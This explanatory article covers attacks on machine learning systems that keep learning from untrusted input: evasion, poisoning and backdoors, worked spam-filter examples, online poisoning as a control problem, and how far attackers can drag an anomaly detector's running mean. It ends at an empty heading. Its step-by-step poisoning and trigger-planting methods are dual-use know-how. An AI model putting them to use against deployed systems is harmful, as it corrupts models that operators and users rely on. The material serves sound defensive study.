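# How machine learning systems that keep learning from untrusted inputs can be attacked, compared with static models

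## Static and adaptive models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns its behaviour from data, and of defences against them. Much of what an attacker can do depends on whether the model is static, meaning it stays fixed after release, or adaptive, meaning it keeps learning from what people send, click, rate or mark as junk. Anyone who supplies that data to an adaptive model has a little influence over how it treats everyone else.

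### Parameters, training and inference

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. In a neural network, the type of model behind chatbots and image recognition, each weight sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights begin as random numbers, and *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes learning simply as a change in them.

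A model's weights change during training. In the usual procedure, as an IBM guide describes it, developers run a large fixed dataset through the model in batches, adjusting the weights as they go, and pass over the whole dataset several times. They then test the model and put it into service. In service, the model performs inference, which means it combines each input with its weights to produce an output. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, so a chatbot's weights stay the same however many questions it answers.

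One line of notation covers any way of changing a model:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), z(t))

Here θ(t) is the set of all parameters at step t, and z(t) is the new data that arrives at that step. The update rule U computes the next parameters from the current parameters and the new data. The data could be a labelled example, a user's rating, or a parameter change computed on someone else's computer.

The standard update rule is gradient descent:

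θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

Gradient descent updates a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output was. The gradient g(t) gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards a smaller loss. The learning rate η sets how far each update moves them.

Suppose a mail provider runs a spam filter with one parameter, θ. The filter multiplies θ by the number of times the word "refund" occurs in a message, and sends the message to the junk folder if the score exceeds 0.5. If θ is 0.2, a message that contains "refund" twice scores 0.4 and lands in the inbox. The recipient marks it as spam, so the score should have been 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the error times the count, (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new θ is 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32,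 and the same message now scores 0.64. One person's click has moved every later message that contains "refund" twice into the junk folder, for every customer of that provider. A real filter has far more parameters and usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, so a single click has a much smaller effect, but in the same direction.

U need not involve gradients. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) describes a language model agent at Pinterest that inspects the weights of a recommender model, edits them directly and uses evaluation results to decide what to try next. On the company's image search model, which has 147 million parameters, a few such edits raised recall at ten (the share of relevant items that appear among the first ten results) by up to 15 percentage points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors,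 describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The newspaper also noted that the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions and that smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper could find no independent replication. The important detail for security is that the researchers chose the practice problems, z(t), so no outsider influenced the update.

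A static model is one whose parameters stay fixed from one release to the next. In the notation above, U returns θ(t) unchanged whatever z(t) contains. An adaptive model is one whose parameters change in deployment in response to data it receives there.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Public systems take in a lot of untrusted input, meaning any example, label, rating or model update from someone the operator cannot vouch for. An attacker can use this input in two basic ways, one that changes the model and one that does not.

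Evasion means choosing an input that the model handles wrongly, without changing the model. A spammer who writes "re-fund" to get past the toy filter is using evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes a better-known case in which small changes to an image can make a vision system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Because the attack doesn't change the weights, the system still classifies the next ordinary stop sign correctly.

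Poisoning means supplying data or updates so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The earlier filter, at θ = 0.2, blocks any message that uses the word "refund" three or more times. The spammer opens an account with the provider, sends himself a message that uses the word twice, and reports it as legitimate mail. The report sets the target score to 0, so the gradient is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and θ falls to 0.12. Messages that use the word three or four times now get through to all users.

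A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A spammer might send thousands of harmless messages with the same odd phrase in the footer and report each one as legitimate, until a filter large enough to pick up the pattern treats the phrase as strong evidence of good mail. He then puts the phrase into real spam. The provider's tests will not reveal the problem, because none of the test messages contains the phrase. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, though someone with direct access to the weights could write one in.

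Poisoning attacks also differ in scope. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse overall, for instance by feeding the filter so many false reports that it marks ordinary mail as spam and customers switch it off. A targeted attack makes the model fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as one competitor's invoices. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy draws the same distinction in different terms, classing data poisoning as a violation of availability and targeted and backdoor poisoning, like evasion, as violations of integrity. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because they may barely change the model's overall accuracy.

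Static models can also be poisoned. If an attacker got malicious material into the training data before release, its effects may remain in the weights. After release, however, new poisoned data cannot affect the weights until the developer trains the next version.

### How soon an input can affect the parameters

Few deployed systems are purely static or purely adaptive throughout their use, so it is more useful to compare them by how long a user's input takes to reach the weights.

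The fastest-adapting systems change their weights while they are still processing a query. Titans, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, pairs a large frozen model with a small memory module. According to Transformer, the module adjusts its own weights whenever the incoming text differs from what it predicted. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes using a compact second network to turn the facts and corrections a user supplies into a small adjustment of a shared base model. The system keeps revising that adjustment during the session.

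Even a model with fixed weights can behave much as if it were learning from its inputs. While a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate values for the text so far, known as the KV cache, and these shape everything it writes next. The commentator Samuel Hammond argues that the cache makes a model behave as if its weights had changed. This is a reasonable description of the model's behaviour, but the model still counts as static because the cache belongs to one conversation and the weights used for everyone else stay the same.

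A delay of hours is rarer. The main documented case is Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the company trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept and reject, and that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the parameters) and collect the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar cycle of about five hours for Cursor's coding agent, Composer.

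With periodic retraining, the delay is days, weeks or months. Most large language models are updated this way. A developer may collect feedback from users, train the existing model a little further on it (fine-tuning), evaluate the new version and only then replace the old one. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes this cycle. Such a model is static between releases but changes over a year, because a user's rating from March can help shape the version released in June. An attacker has to wait longer than with Cursor's arrangement, and there are more chances for someone to inspect the data on the way.

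The inputs to a fully static model never affect its parameters. For example, a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer stays the same unless its owner retrains it, and an image classifier in a camera stays the same if the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

Besides differing in delay, models can differ in which parts change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen base model, and Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Poisoned data used to train one customer's added weights would affect that customer but leave the base model unchanged. Google's Nested Learning gofurther by having parts of a single network update at different speeds. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes fast components that handle the immediate context, slower ones that capture stable patterns, and deep layers that stay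 mostly fixed. Calling a whole product of this sort "static" or "adaptive" would be too vague without specifying which weights an outsider's data can reach, how quickly, and who else relies on them.

### Adaptive deployment in late 2026

Adaptive deployment is common and long established outside language models. Since the early 2000s, spam filters have learned from the mail that users mark as junk, because spammers rewrite their messages once a fixed filter starts to catch them. Fraudsters also adapt, so payment companies refit their detection models as cases are confirmed. Recommender systems have to keep up with new items and changing tastes, and Subbian says that the large ones on the web change mainly through retraining or fine-tuning. Much of this adaptation happens through scheduled retraining, so a click does not usually change a model's weights immediately. It is hard to know from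 outside how often a given bank or mail provider retrains, since neither has much reason to reveal this to attackers.

Large language models are mostly fixed between releases. Praising a chatbot does not change its weights, and an assistant that appears to remember a user from last week is retrieving notes from a separate database. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that the most advanced models did not yet have continual learning at scale, meaning the ability to keep learning while in use without losing what they had already learned. In September, Hernández-Lobato still described a conventional model's weights as frozen after training.

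Developers have technical reasons for keeping models static. A network that trains on new material tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed more than 35 years ago. Security is another reason. Transformer points out that bad actors could easily turn a model racist if it updated on every piece of user feedback. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, told IBM's news site that static weights are how modern AI builds trust, because what worked yesterday should work today.

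Cursor is the clearest exception, and a market for similar arrangements is growing. Inc. Russia reports on Trajectory, an 18-person startup whose platform gathers data on how well a model performs inside a customer's applications and then retrains it automatically. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to train models in contract analysis and company valuation. The founders say that people keep control of the training process. These specialised products have a narrower set of users than a general chatbot, so they aren't evidence that a general assistant could safely learn from any user.

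### How soon language models will learn continually

Predictions of when AI systems will be able to learn continually vary widely. In the summer of 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and in December his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution during 2026. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said it would take about a decade to work through the shortcomings of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median estimate for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does was 2032, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028.

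Part of the disagreement is about what would count as continual learning. In February 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected written skills and context to solve most of the problem, and expected this to be clear within the year. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise predicts that stored notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Both forecasts could come true without any change to a model's weights.

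Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sets out that case fairly before rejecting it. If new employees need six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context window, the text it can consider at once. He objects that a store of raw context cannot keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that people learn by compressing experience, which helps them generalise. He also estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and considers it wasteful that the model learns nothing from this.

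Hammond's forecast, also from February, lies between these positions. He expects developers to try turning what a model learned in a session into a small parameter update, which they could check against the old version before the next session. But he doubts they would gain much from this while better base models arrive every few months.

Others think that changing the weights directly is nearer than it looks. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues this from recent research, and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has a stake in the claim, having just co-founded a laboratory to build agents that learn continuously. The technical work of late 2026 leaves the question open. Hernández-Lobato's paper proposes a design and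 a way to test it, and the model that rewrote its own weights did so in a closed workspace, starting from the original weights each time. Douglas's year is nearly over, and no large developer appears to have announced a general assistant whose weights learn from its conversations.

An attacker's options depend on who is right. If Mowshowitz is, language models stay static in the sense used here, and attacks on what they remember have to go through notes and documents, whereas if Patel is, users' conversations routinely become training data. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports the answers of a handful of AI safety researchers to related questions, in a survey it describes as fairly low-effort. Five of the seven who answered put the chance of widespread continually learning agents within three years below 50%. Everyone who answered the question on security expected continual learning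 to give attackers more opportunities for harmful fine-tuning. One respondent thought this was why laboratories had held back, since they cannot know what a user will write and so cannot control what the model would become.

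## What an attacker gains when inputs can change the model

With a static model, an attacker can choose only what the model reads. If the model keeps learning, the attacker can also send inputs to change its parameters, and wait until it has changed before sending the input that matters to them. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave an early account of this difference in a taxonomy of attacks with three axes. The first is the attacker's influence. Poisoning is causative because it alters training, while evasion is exploratory because the attacker only looks for mistakes the model already makes. The second axis is whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate. The third is whether it violates integrity, by getting harmful input through, or availability, by causing so many errors that people can no longer use the system.

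Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) expressed the influence axis as two games. In the exploratory game, the defender picks a learning procedure and the attacker picks the data the trained model is evaluated on. In the causative game, the attacker also influences the training data. This can't leave him worse off, because he could always supply ordinary training data and rely on evasion.

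That argument compares the same learning procedure with and without an attacker tampering with its training data, so it doesn't show that a static spam filter is safer than an adaptive one. The adaptive filter also learns from honest users' reports of new tricks such as "re-fund".

### Choosing an input and steering the parameters

In evasion the attacker looks for the smallest change to an input x that changes the model's output. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the problem in roughly this form:

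minimise distance(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′; θ) ≠ f(x; θ)

A static model's output for an input x is f(x; θ), where θ is constant. An attacker works against the same parameters no matter how many inputs he tries.

With an adaptive model, θ changes as he works. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a control problem, the kind an engineer faces when steering a machine whose present state depends on every earlier command. The state consists of the model's current parameters and the data point about to arrive, z(t). The command is the data point a(t) that the attacker puts in its place. The parameters then follow

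θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), a(t))

and the attacker chooses the sequence a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on to minimise

Σ γ^t · [λ · H(θ(t)) + C(z(t), a(t))]

The function H is small when the parameters are as the attacker wants them. It could be the distance to some target set of parameters, or the loss on one example with the label he wants the model to give it. C is the penalty for altering the data, which could represent effort or the risk of being noticed. The weight λ sets how much he cares about the result relative to that penalty, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less.

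The one-word spam filter from the previous section shows the trade-off. It starts at θ = 0.2 with a learning rate of 0.1. Each time the spammer reports a message containing "refund" twice as legitimate, θ falls by 40%, to 0.12, then 0.072, then 0.043. After three reports, spam can use the word eleven times and still reach the inbox. A single report of a message that uses the word three times would lower θ further, from 0.2 to 0.02. But that message would start in the junk folder, and an account that repeatedly marks junk as legitimate is easier to spot.

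Attackers seem to gain a good deal from planning ahead. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, attackers who planned did nearly as well as one who knew all the future data, while attackers who optimised each step separately achieved little. The planners made large alterations early, then used small ones to hold the parameters in place.

This threat model (what the attacker knows, controls and wants) gives the attacker a lot of power. The attacker knows the update rule, the starting parameters and all the data so far, and can alter any item before the model learns from it. A mail customer can add messages but can't rewrite everyone else's. The threat model is therefore a better guide to the worst case than to what an ordinary spammer could do.

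Poisoning a model's training data before release is a simpler problem than attacking a model that keeps learning from its inputs. Zhu describes it as a control problem with a single step, because the attacker commits to a whole dataset before learning begins.

### The effect of one input on another

The control formulation leaves open how much a single input can do. For gradient descent there is a short answer. Write ℓ(θ, z) for the loss on an example z, and ∇ℓ(θ, z) for the gradient of that loss. Training on the attacker's example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(θ, z). If the move is small, the loss on another person's input x changes by approximately the gradient of that loss multiplied by the move:

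ℓ(θ(t+1), x) − ℓ(θ(t), x) ≈ −η · [∇ℓ(θ(t), x) · ∇ℓ(θ(t), z)]

The term in square brackets is the dot product of the two gradients, calculated by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding up the results. Training on z makes the model better on x if the dot product is positive and worse if it is negative. The dot product is zero if the two examples depend on entirely separate parameters.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived this formula in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to trace a model's predictions back to the training examples that influenced them, not to attack models. They checked it on a network with 240,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

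The formula ignores a term of order η², so it works for small steps. It also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls unrealistic. In a batch of b examples, each example's gradient is weighted by 1/b, and more elaborate optimisers need a different formula.

In the toy filter, let z be the spammer's message with "refund" twice, reported as legitimate, and let x be a piece of spam with "refund" three times on its way to another customer. At θ = 0.2, the gradient on z is 0.8, as before, and the gradient on x is (0.6 − 1) × 3 = −1.2. Their product is −0.96, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the formula predicts that the loss on x rises by 0.096. It actually rises by 0.125, because that learning rate produces a large step for this filter. At a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.0096 and the actual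 rise is 0.0099.

The formula does not depend on whether z is false, harmful or strange. In a filter with one weight per word, the gradient on a message is the filter's error multiplied by the word counts, so the dot product is large whenever the two messages share many words and the filter is wrong about both. Barreno and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words occur. The message he sends first is harmless advice, so a member of staff who checked its "legitimate" label would find nothing to correct.

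The attacker has to find examples on which the filter makes an error. If the filter already gives the harmless message a score of 0, the gradient is zero and the report changes nothing. The defender can make some use of this. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a set of small photographs, then ranked every example by its effect on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. But the spammer's message about watches has a true label, and such a ranking could easily miss it if the filter is only moderately wrong about it.

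Honest users affect one another through the same dot product. When one customer reports a new scam, the filter gets better at catching it for everyone because the gradients point in similar directions. An operator can limit how far any one report moves the parameters, but the shared filter can keep learning only if reports can affect other users.

### How long the effect lasts

An attacker who changes a model's parameters can keep affecting people after he stops, unless later data undo the change, whereas an evasion attack has to work each time he uses it.

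Suppose that honest data alone would hold a parameter at some value θ*. Near θ*, the average loss on those data is shaped like a bowl with curvature h, which means that its gradient is h · (θ − θ*). Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the distance from θ* by (1 − ηh). If the attacker has displaced the parameter by d, what remains after n more steps is

d · (1 − ηh)^n

With h = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 5% of the displacement, so half of it is gone after about 14 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes only 0.5%, and halving the displacement takes about 138 steps.

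The smaller learning rate also makes the initial displacement d smaller, since d is the learning rate times the gradient. For a gradient of 0.8, d is 0.08 in the faster model and 0.008 in the slower one. Summed over all later steps, however, the displacement is d/(ηh), or 1.6 in both models. Lowering the learning rate spreads the same total over ten times as many steps.

That can still help, because a spam filter makes a yes-or-no decision and a displacement of 0.008 may not push any message across the threshold. It helps less against an attacker who keeps sending malicious inputs, because in the slower model the earlier displacements have barely faded when the next one arrives. If one step in every hundred includes such an input, the average displacement is 0.016 at either learning rate.

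The calculation also depends heavily on h, which reflects how much honest data affect the parameter. If no honest message contains a certain phrase, honest mail does not change the weight for that phrase. The curvature h is then zero, so the factor (1 − ηh) is exactly 1 and the displacement stays. This is one reason an odd phrase makes a good backdoor trigger.

Deep networks recover from poisoning more easily than this suggests. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 10% of the data once, then kept fine-tuning the models on clean data. They changed the images gradually by rotating handwritten digits or shifting the hue of photographs. Backdoors planted before deployment initially worked at least 99% of the time but weakened as the updates continued, while accuracy on ordinary images held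 steady. The backdoors faded sooner with larger learning rates and lasted longer with repeated poisoning.

A model's response to an image trigger probably relies on many of the same weights as ordinary visual features, so training on clean data can disturb it. The researchers also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. Their proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks lack, and their experiments used small image models, so a large language model may forget at a different speed.

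These results favour adaptive models in one respect. A backdoor planted in a static model before release stays for as long as the model is in service, because the model never trains on new, clean data that could gradually remove it.

### Reach, accumulation and feedback

A successful evasion gets one input past the model. The attacker can reuse that input and try it on every copy of a static model, but he has to deliver it each time. A poisoned update can change how the model treats messages that other people write and send, without the attacker doing anything more. This works only if the update changes parameters that those people share and its gradient overlaps with the gradients of their inputs. If every customer has a separate filter, a spammer who reports his own messages mis-trains only his own filter.

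Small changes can also accumulate in an adaptive model, because each new input adds to the changes made by earlier ones, whereas a static model's parameters stay fixed. An attacker gains from this if his inputs move the parameters faster than legitimate data move them back, and if no individual step prompts anyone to stop him.

Barreno and colleagues calculated in 2006 how many points an attacker needs to shift a simple anomaly detector. The detector averages its past data and treats anything within a fixed radius of that average as normal. It retrains from time to time, using only points it has already accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept something far outside that radius places points right on the edge, on the side nearest his target, so that each retraining moves the average towards the target. He needs fewer points if he spreads them over more retrainings. Moving the average by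 three radii takes at least 27 points over four retrainings, but the minimum falls to about 10 over ten retrainings.

Those figures assume that all the data come from the attacker. If the detector starts with 100 honest points, the same move takes at least about 1,900 attack points, and the number grows exponentially with the distance. This detector becomes harder to move as data accumulate because every old point keeps its weight in the average. A model with a constant learning rate does not become harder to move in this way.

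Changes to a model can build up without being visible. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack on an image classifier whose accuracy stayed within its usual range for 1,000 updates. The next update, on a clean batch of data, cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without this preparation, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%. The simulated attacker was powerful, able to alter every image in each of the 1,000 batches and to use the model's current parameters to choose the alterations.

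That attacker also relied on feedback. He could adjust each batch to the model's current state, which someone who poisons a dataset before training cannot do. According to Zhang and colleagues, poisoning a live data stream is potentially more serious than poisoning a fixed dataset because the attacker can watch the effect and adapt.

An outsider rarely sees the model's parameters, but he may not need them. The spammer can open a second account, send himself a test message and see which folder it lands in. If his last few reports had no effect, he can try different words. Barreno and colleagues point out that any response, such as "Request denied", helps an attacker learn what a system accepts, and that a few well-chosen probes may be enough if he knows the learning algorithm.

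An attacker can get feedback from both static and adaptive models, and in one way a static model is easier to probe. It doesn't change until the next release, so an attacker can study it over months. What an attacker learned about an adaptive model last week may be out of date, because other people's data have changed it too. The attacker can use feedback to adjust an attack on an adaptive model only by observing the model faster than other people's data change it.

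### Outdated tests and legitimate change

A test result applies only to the checkpoint the developer tested. A static model stays at that checkpoint, so a stop sign it classified correctly before release will get the same answer a year later. An adaptive model may pass the same test in the morning and fail it by the evening. An attacker can exploit this if he can change the parameters enough to get the behavior he wants before the next test. Testing after every update reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a test can detect only the failures it measures. In the simulation by Pang and colleagues, a test of overall accuracy just before the final update would have found nothing wrong.

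Legitimate change makes detection harder still. If a static model's weights change between releases, something has gone wrong, and comparing the deployed file with the original will show it. An adaptive model is supposed to change, so a difference in its weights doesn't by itself reveal an attack. Nor can an operator freeze the model at every unexpected shift, because it often has to change to stay accurate. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a digit classifier that received no updates fell from 99% accuracy to 46% after fifteen rounds of gradual rotation.

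An attacker can hide within ordinary change if his influence is about as gradual and points in a believable direction. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual causative attacks might be hard to detect, though they also listed drift among the side effects that could give an attacker away. Detection depends largely on whether the operator has trusted data for comparison. For example, if legitimate mail about refunds really has become more common since a product recall, the increase should also appear in messages from long-standing customers. If it appears only in messages from new accounts, the operator has reason to suspect those accounts.

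### The design choices that set the exposure

How much an attacker can gain depends largely on four decisions by the operator: what outsiders may supply, what checks it must pass, how quickly it changes the model, and how many people share the model's parameters.

An outsider who can send messages but not label them has less control than one who can do both. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues note that careful labelling by hand can take the choice of label away from the attacker. But the attack in their watch seller example works even with a true label. The share of the data under the attacker's control matters too. They cite a 1993 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that an attacker who controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reliably getting its error rate down to ε. For an error rate of 1%, that fraction is just under 1%.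 This worst case assumes the attacker has complete freedom over his examples, so one bad report in a hundred won't necessarily ruin a real filter.

Frequent retraining helps both the attacker and the developer. A system like Cursor's autocomplete model gives an attacker many chances a week to see what his last attempt did, while a model that its developer retrains every three months gives him four a year. Similarly, an attacker targeting the anomaly detector by a fixed deadline needs more points if there are fewer retrainings before it. But infrequent retraining also delays repair. If poisoned data get into a quarterly release, users may have to live with the result for three months unless the developer steps in sooner.

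Sharing parameters widely lets one poisoned update affect more people, but it also increases the amount of honest data that counteracts the update. Barreno and colleagues compare local and shared training for network intrusion detectors. A detector that learns only from its own network has little data and can't learn about a new kind of intrusion before encountering it. A detector shared by many organisations adapts faster, but an intruder with access to the same public detector can check in advance that an attack will go undetected. Some systems combine shared and local training, but in 2006 the security consequences were not well understood.

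Defenders can check the data, the size of each update, or the new parameters before they reach users. Zhu suggests that these checks should generally aim to limit how far an attacker can control the learner. The anomaly detector checked its data by retraining only on points it had accepted, but the attacker evaded this check by staying just inside the boundary. Barreno and colleagues also propose testing the retrained model on a special set of known intrusions and close variants. This test would expose a detector that had learned to let those intrusions through, but it could easily miss training aimed at an intrusion outside the set.

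## Online learning: moving a model by small steps

In online learning, a model updates its parameters after each new example or small batch, without waiting for a scheduled retraining. One update rarely moves the model far, so an attacker needs many updates in the same direction, and legitimate data usually pull the model back between them. If the model is a running average, one can calculate how far an attacker can move it.

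### Dragging a running mean

Suppose that an anomaly detector like the one in the previous section guards a web server. It represents each request as a point, for example by counting the short strings of characters in it, and accepts those within a distance r of its running mean m. An online version updates the mean after every accepted request x(t):

m(t+1) = m(t) + η · (x(t) − m(t))

This is gradient descent with half the squared distance between m and x(t) as the loss, so η is the learning rate.

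Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the best attack on a detector of this kind. The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit that lies outside the radius. He can send requests but can't alter anyone else's, and he always knows where the mean is. That last assumption is more realistic than it looks, because someone who can watch traffic to the same server can estimate the mean. His best move is always the one described earlier, which is to send a request at the point on the edge of the accepted region nearest the exploit. Each such request moves the mean towards the exploit by ηr.

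Suppose r is 1, the mean starts at 0, and the exploit is at 3. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no honest traffic, each request moves the mean 0.01 closer to the exploit. After 200 requests the mean is at 2, and the detector accepts the exploit because it is now on the edge of the accepted region. After 300 requests the mean has reached the exploit.

The attack is much slower if the mean weights all past points equally, as in Barreno and colleagues' calculation, because the learning rate is then one divided by the number of points so far. Starting from 1,000 points, i attack points move the mean by about ln(1 + i/1,000). Moving it a distance D therefore takes about 1,000 · (e^D − 1) points, or 6,400 for D = 2 and 19,100 for D = 3.

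Part of that difference comes from memory size, since a learning rate of 0.01 corresponds to a memory of only about 100 points. A constant rate of 0.001 makes a fairer comparison. The table shows how many attack points it takes to move each detector's mean the stated distance, again with r = 1 and no honest traffic.

| Distance moved | Constant rate 0.01 | Constant rate 0.001 | All history, from 1,000 points |
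|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 18 | 180 | about 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 3 | 300 | 3,000 | about 19,100 |

When a model remembers all its past data, the effort needed to move it grows exponentially with distance. This protects it well against a distant target but hardly at all against a near one, and Kloft and Laskov found that real exploits are near. They recorded web requests at a German research institute and generated 20 kinds of exploit with Metasploit, a tool for testing security. All 20 lay within 0.18 radii of the edge of the accepted region, too close for the exponential growth to add much to the attacker's effort.

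A detector that keeps all its past data also adapts more and more slowly. After a million requests, it needs another million to move halfway towards a new pattern of legitimate traffic. An operator who chose online learning to keep up with change will therefore want to discard old data, but Kloft and Laskov found that every way of doing so they examined let the attacker progress in proportion to the number of points sent. They tried dropping the oldest point, a random point, and the point nearest to the new arrival. In simulations with many dimensions, dropping the nearest point was even easier to attack than the simple update above, although it looks safer because it keeps the remaining data varied. On the recorded web traffic, a detector of this type trained on 250 requests accepted each exploit after the attacker had sent at most 35% of that number.

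### The ceiling set by honest traffic

These calculations leave out everyone else who uses the server. Suppose that a share p of the requests comes from the attacker and the rest are honest requests at 0. In an average step, the attacker pushes the mean outwards by p · η · r, while honest requests pull it back by (1 − p) · η · m. The two balance when

m = p · r / (1 − p)

An attacker who sends 10% of the traffic can hold the mean at 0.11, and one who sends a third of it can hold it at 0.5. The learning rate cancels out, as it did for the repeated attack in the previous section.

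At p = 1/2 the mean settles at 1, which equals r, so the honest requests at 0 are on the edge of the accepted region. If the mean moves any further, the detector rejects them and stops learning from them. Nothing then moves the mean back, and the attacker can shift it as far as he likes. If p is below 1/2, he can never get the exploit 3 away accepted, because the mean would have to reach 2. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential effort needed to attack a detector that keeps all its past data.

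Nearby exploits need a much smaller share of the traffic. Rearranging the formula, a shift of D radii requires p = D/(1 + D), which came to between 5.5% and 15.2% for the 20 exploits. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack for one exploit where the formula gave 15.2%, and it failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. Sending 15% of the requests would be expensive on a popular site but would cost almost nothing on a site with a few hundred visitors a day.

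Honest requests are spread out, so as the mean moves, those on the far side fall outside the radius first. The remaining requests pull the mean back less, even before the attacker has half the traffic. Kloft and Laskov propose watching the false alarm rate and, if it passes a limit, restoring a safe version and switching off learning. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who sends 10% of the traffic can hold the mean at no more than about 0.117, compared with 0.111 if the detector never rejects an honest request. They measured false alarms on 500 requests they knew to be honest, and an operator without such a set couldn't tell a false alarm from a real one.

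### When to attack

The running mean is easy to attack in that the best move never changes. Timing matters when the target is a classifier and the attacker can corrupt only a few examples. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) looked for the best times to corrupt examples. Their attacker knows the whole stream and its order in advance, and can replace a limited number of examples. He can't use extreme values because the learner forces every feature into the range from −1 to 1.

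The experiments tested attacks on linear classifiers using four datasets: artificial points, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and a standard collection of spam. The learning rate was constant, fell slowly (in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number), or fell fast (in proportion to 1/t). Some attackers wanted to ruin only the final classifier, as an attacker might if a company trains a classifier on a stream of data and then releases it. Others wanted to cause as many errors as possible during training.

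With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream. This fits the decay formula from the previous section, in which honest data gradually reduce an early displacement. Attackers who wanted errors throughout the stream did better near the start, where the damage would last longest, though their changes were more spread out on the image datasets. With a fast-falling rate, the start was best for both goals because the early steps are large and the later ones are too small to undo them.

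One attack used part of its budget on the opening examples and the remainder at regular intervals through the rest of the stream. It was generally the best way to cause errors throughout the stream. When the learning rate fell quickly, the attack worked best with 75% of the budget at the start, the largest share that Wang and Chaudhuri tried.

Wang and Chaudhuri concluded that fast-falling learning rates are especially vulnerable, which seems to contradict the running mean, where a falling rate protected the detector. The results differ because the rate had already fallen in one case and not in the other. The detector had learned from 1,000 honest points before the attack began, so its steps were small. Wang and Chaudhuri also started their classifiers from weights trained on clean data, but they set the learning rate to its highest value when the attack began. A falling rate preserves whatever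 the model learned early, including anything it learned from an attacker's data.

Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the classifiers from the second half of the stream so far, so that a few examples can't have too much influence, but they leave open how well this resists attack. In their experiments, carefully computed changes beat simple label flips on every dataset except the artificial one. They also beat an attack designed for a fixed dataset, which ignored the order of the stream. This suggests that a spammer who can only mark messages as "not spam" would do less damage than this attacker, who can rewrite examples and knows which ones come later.

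### Preparing a sudden failure

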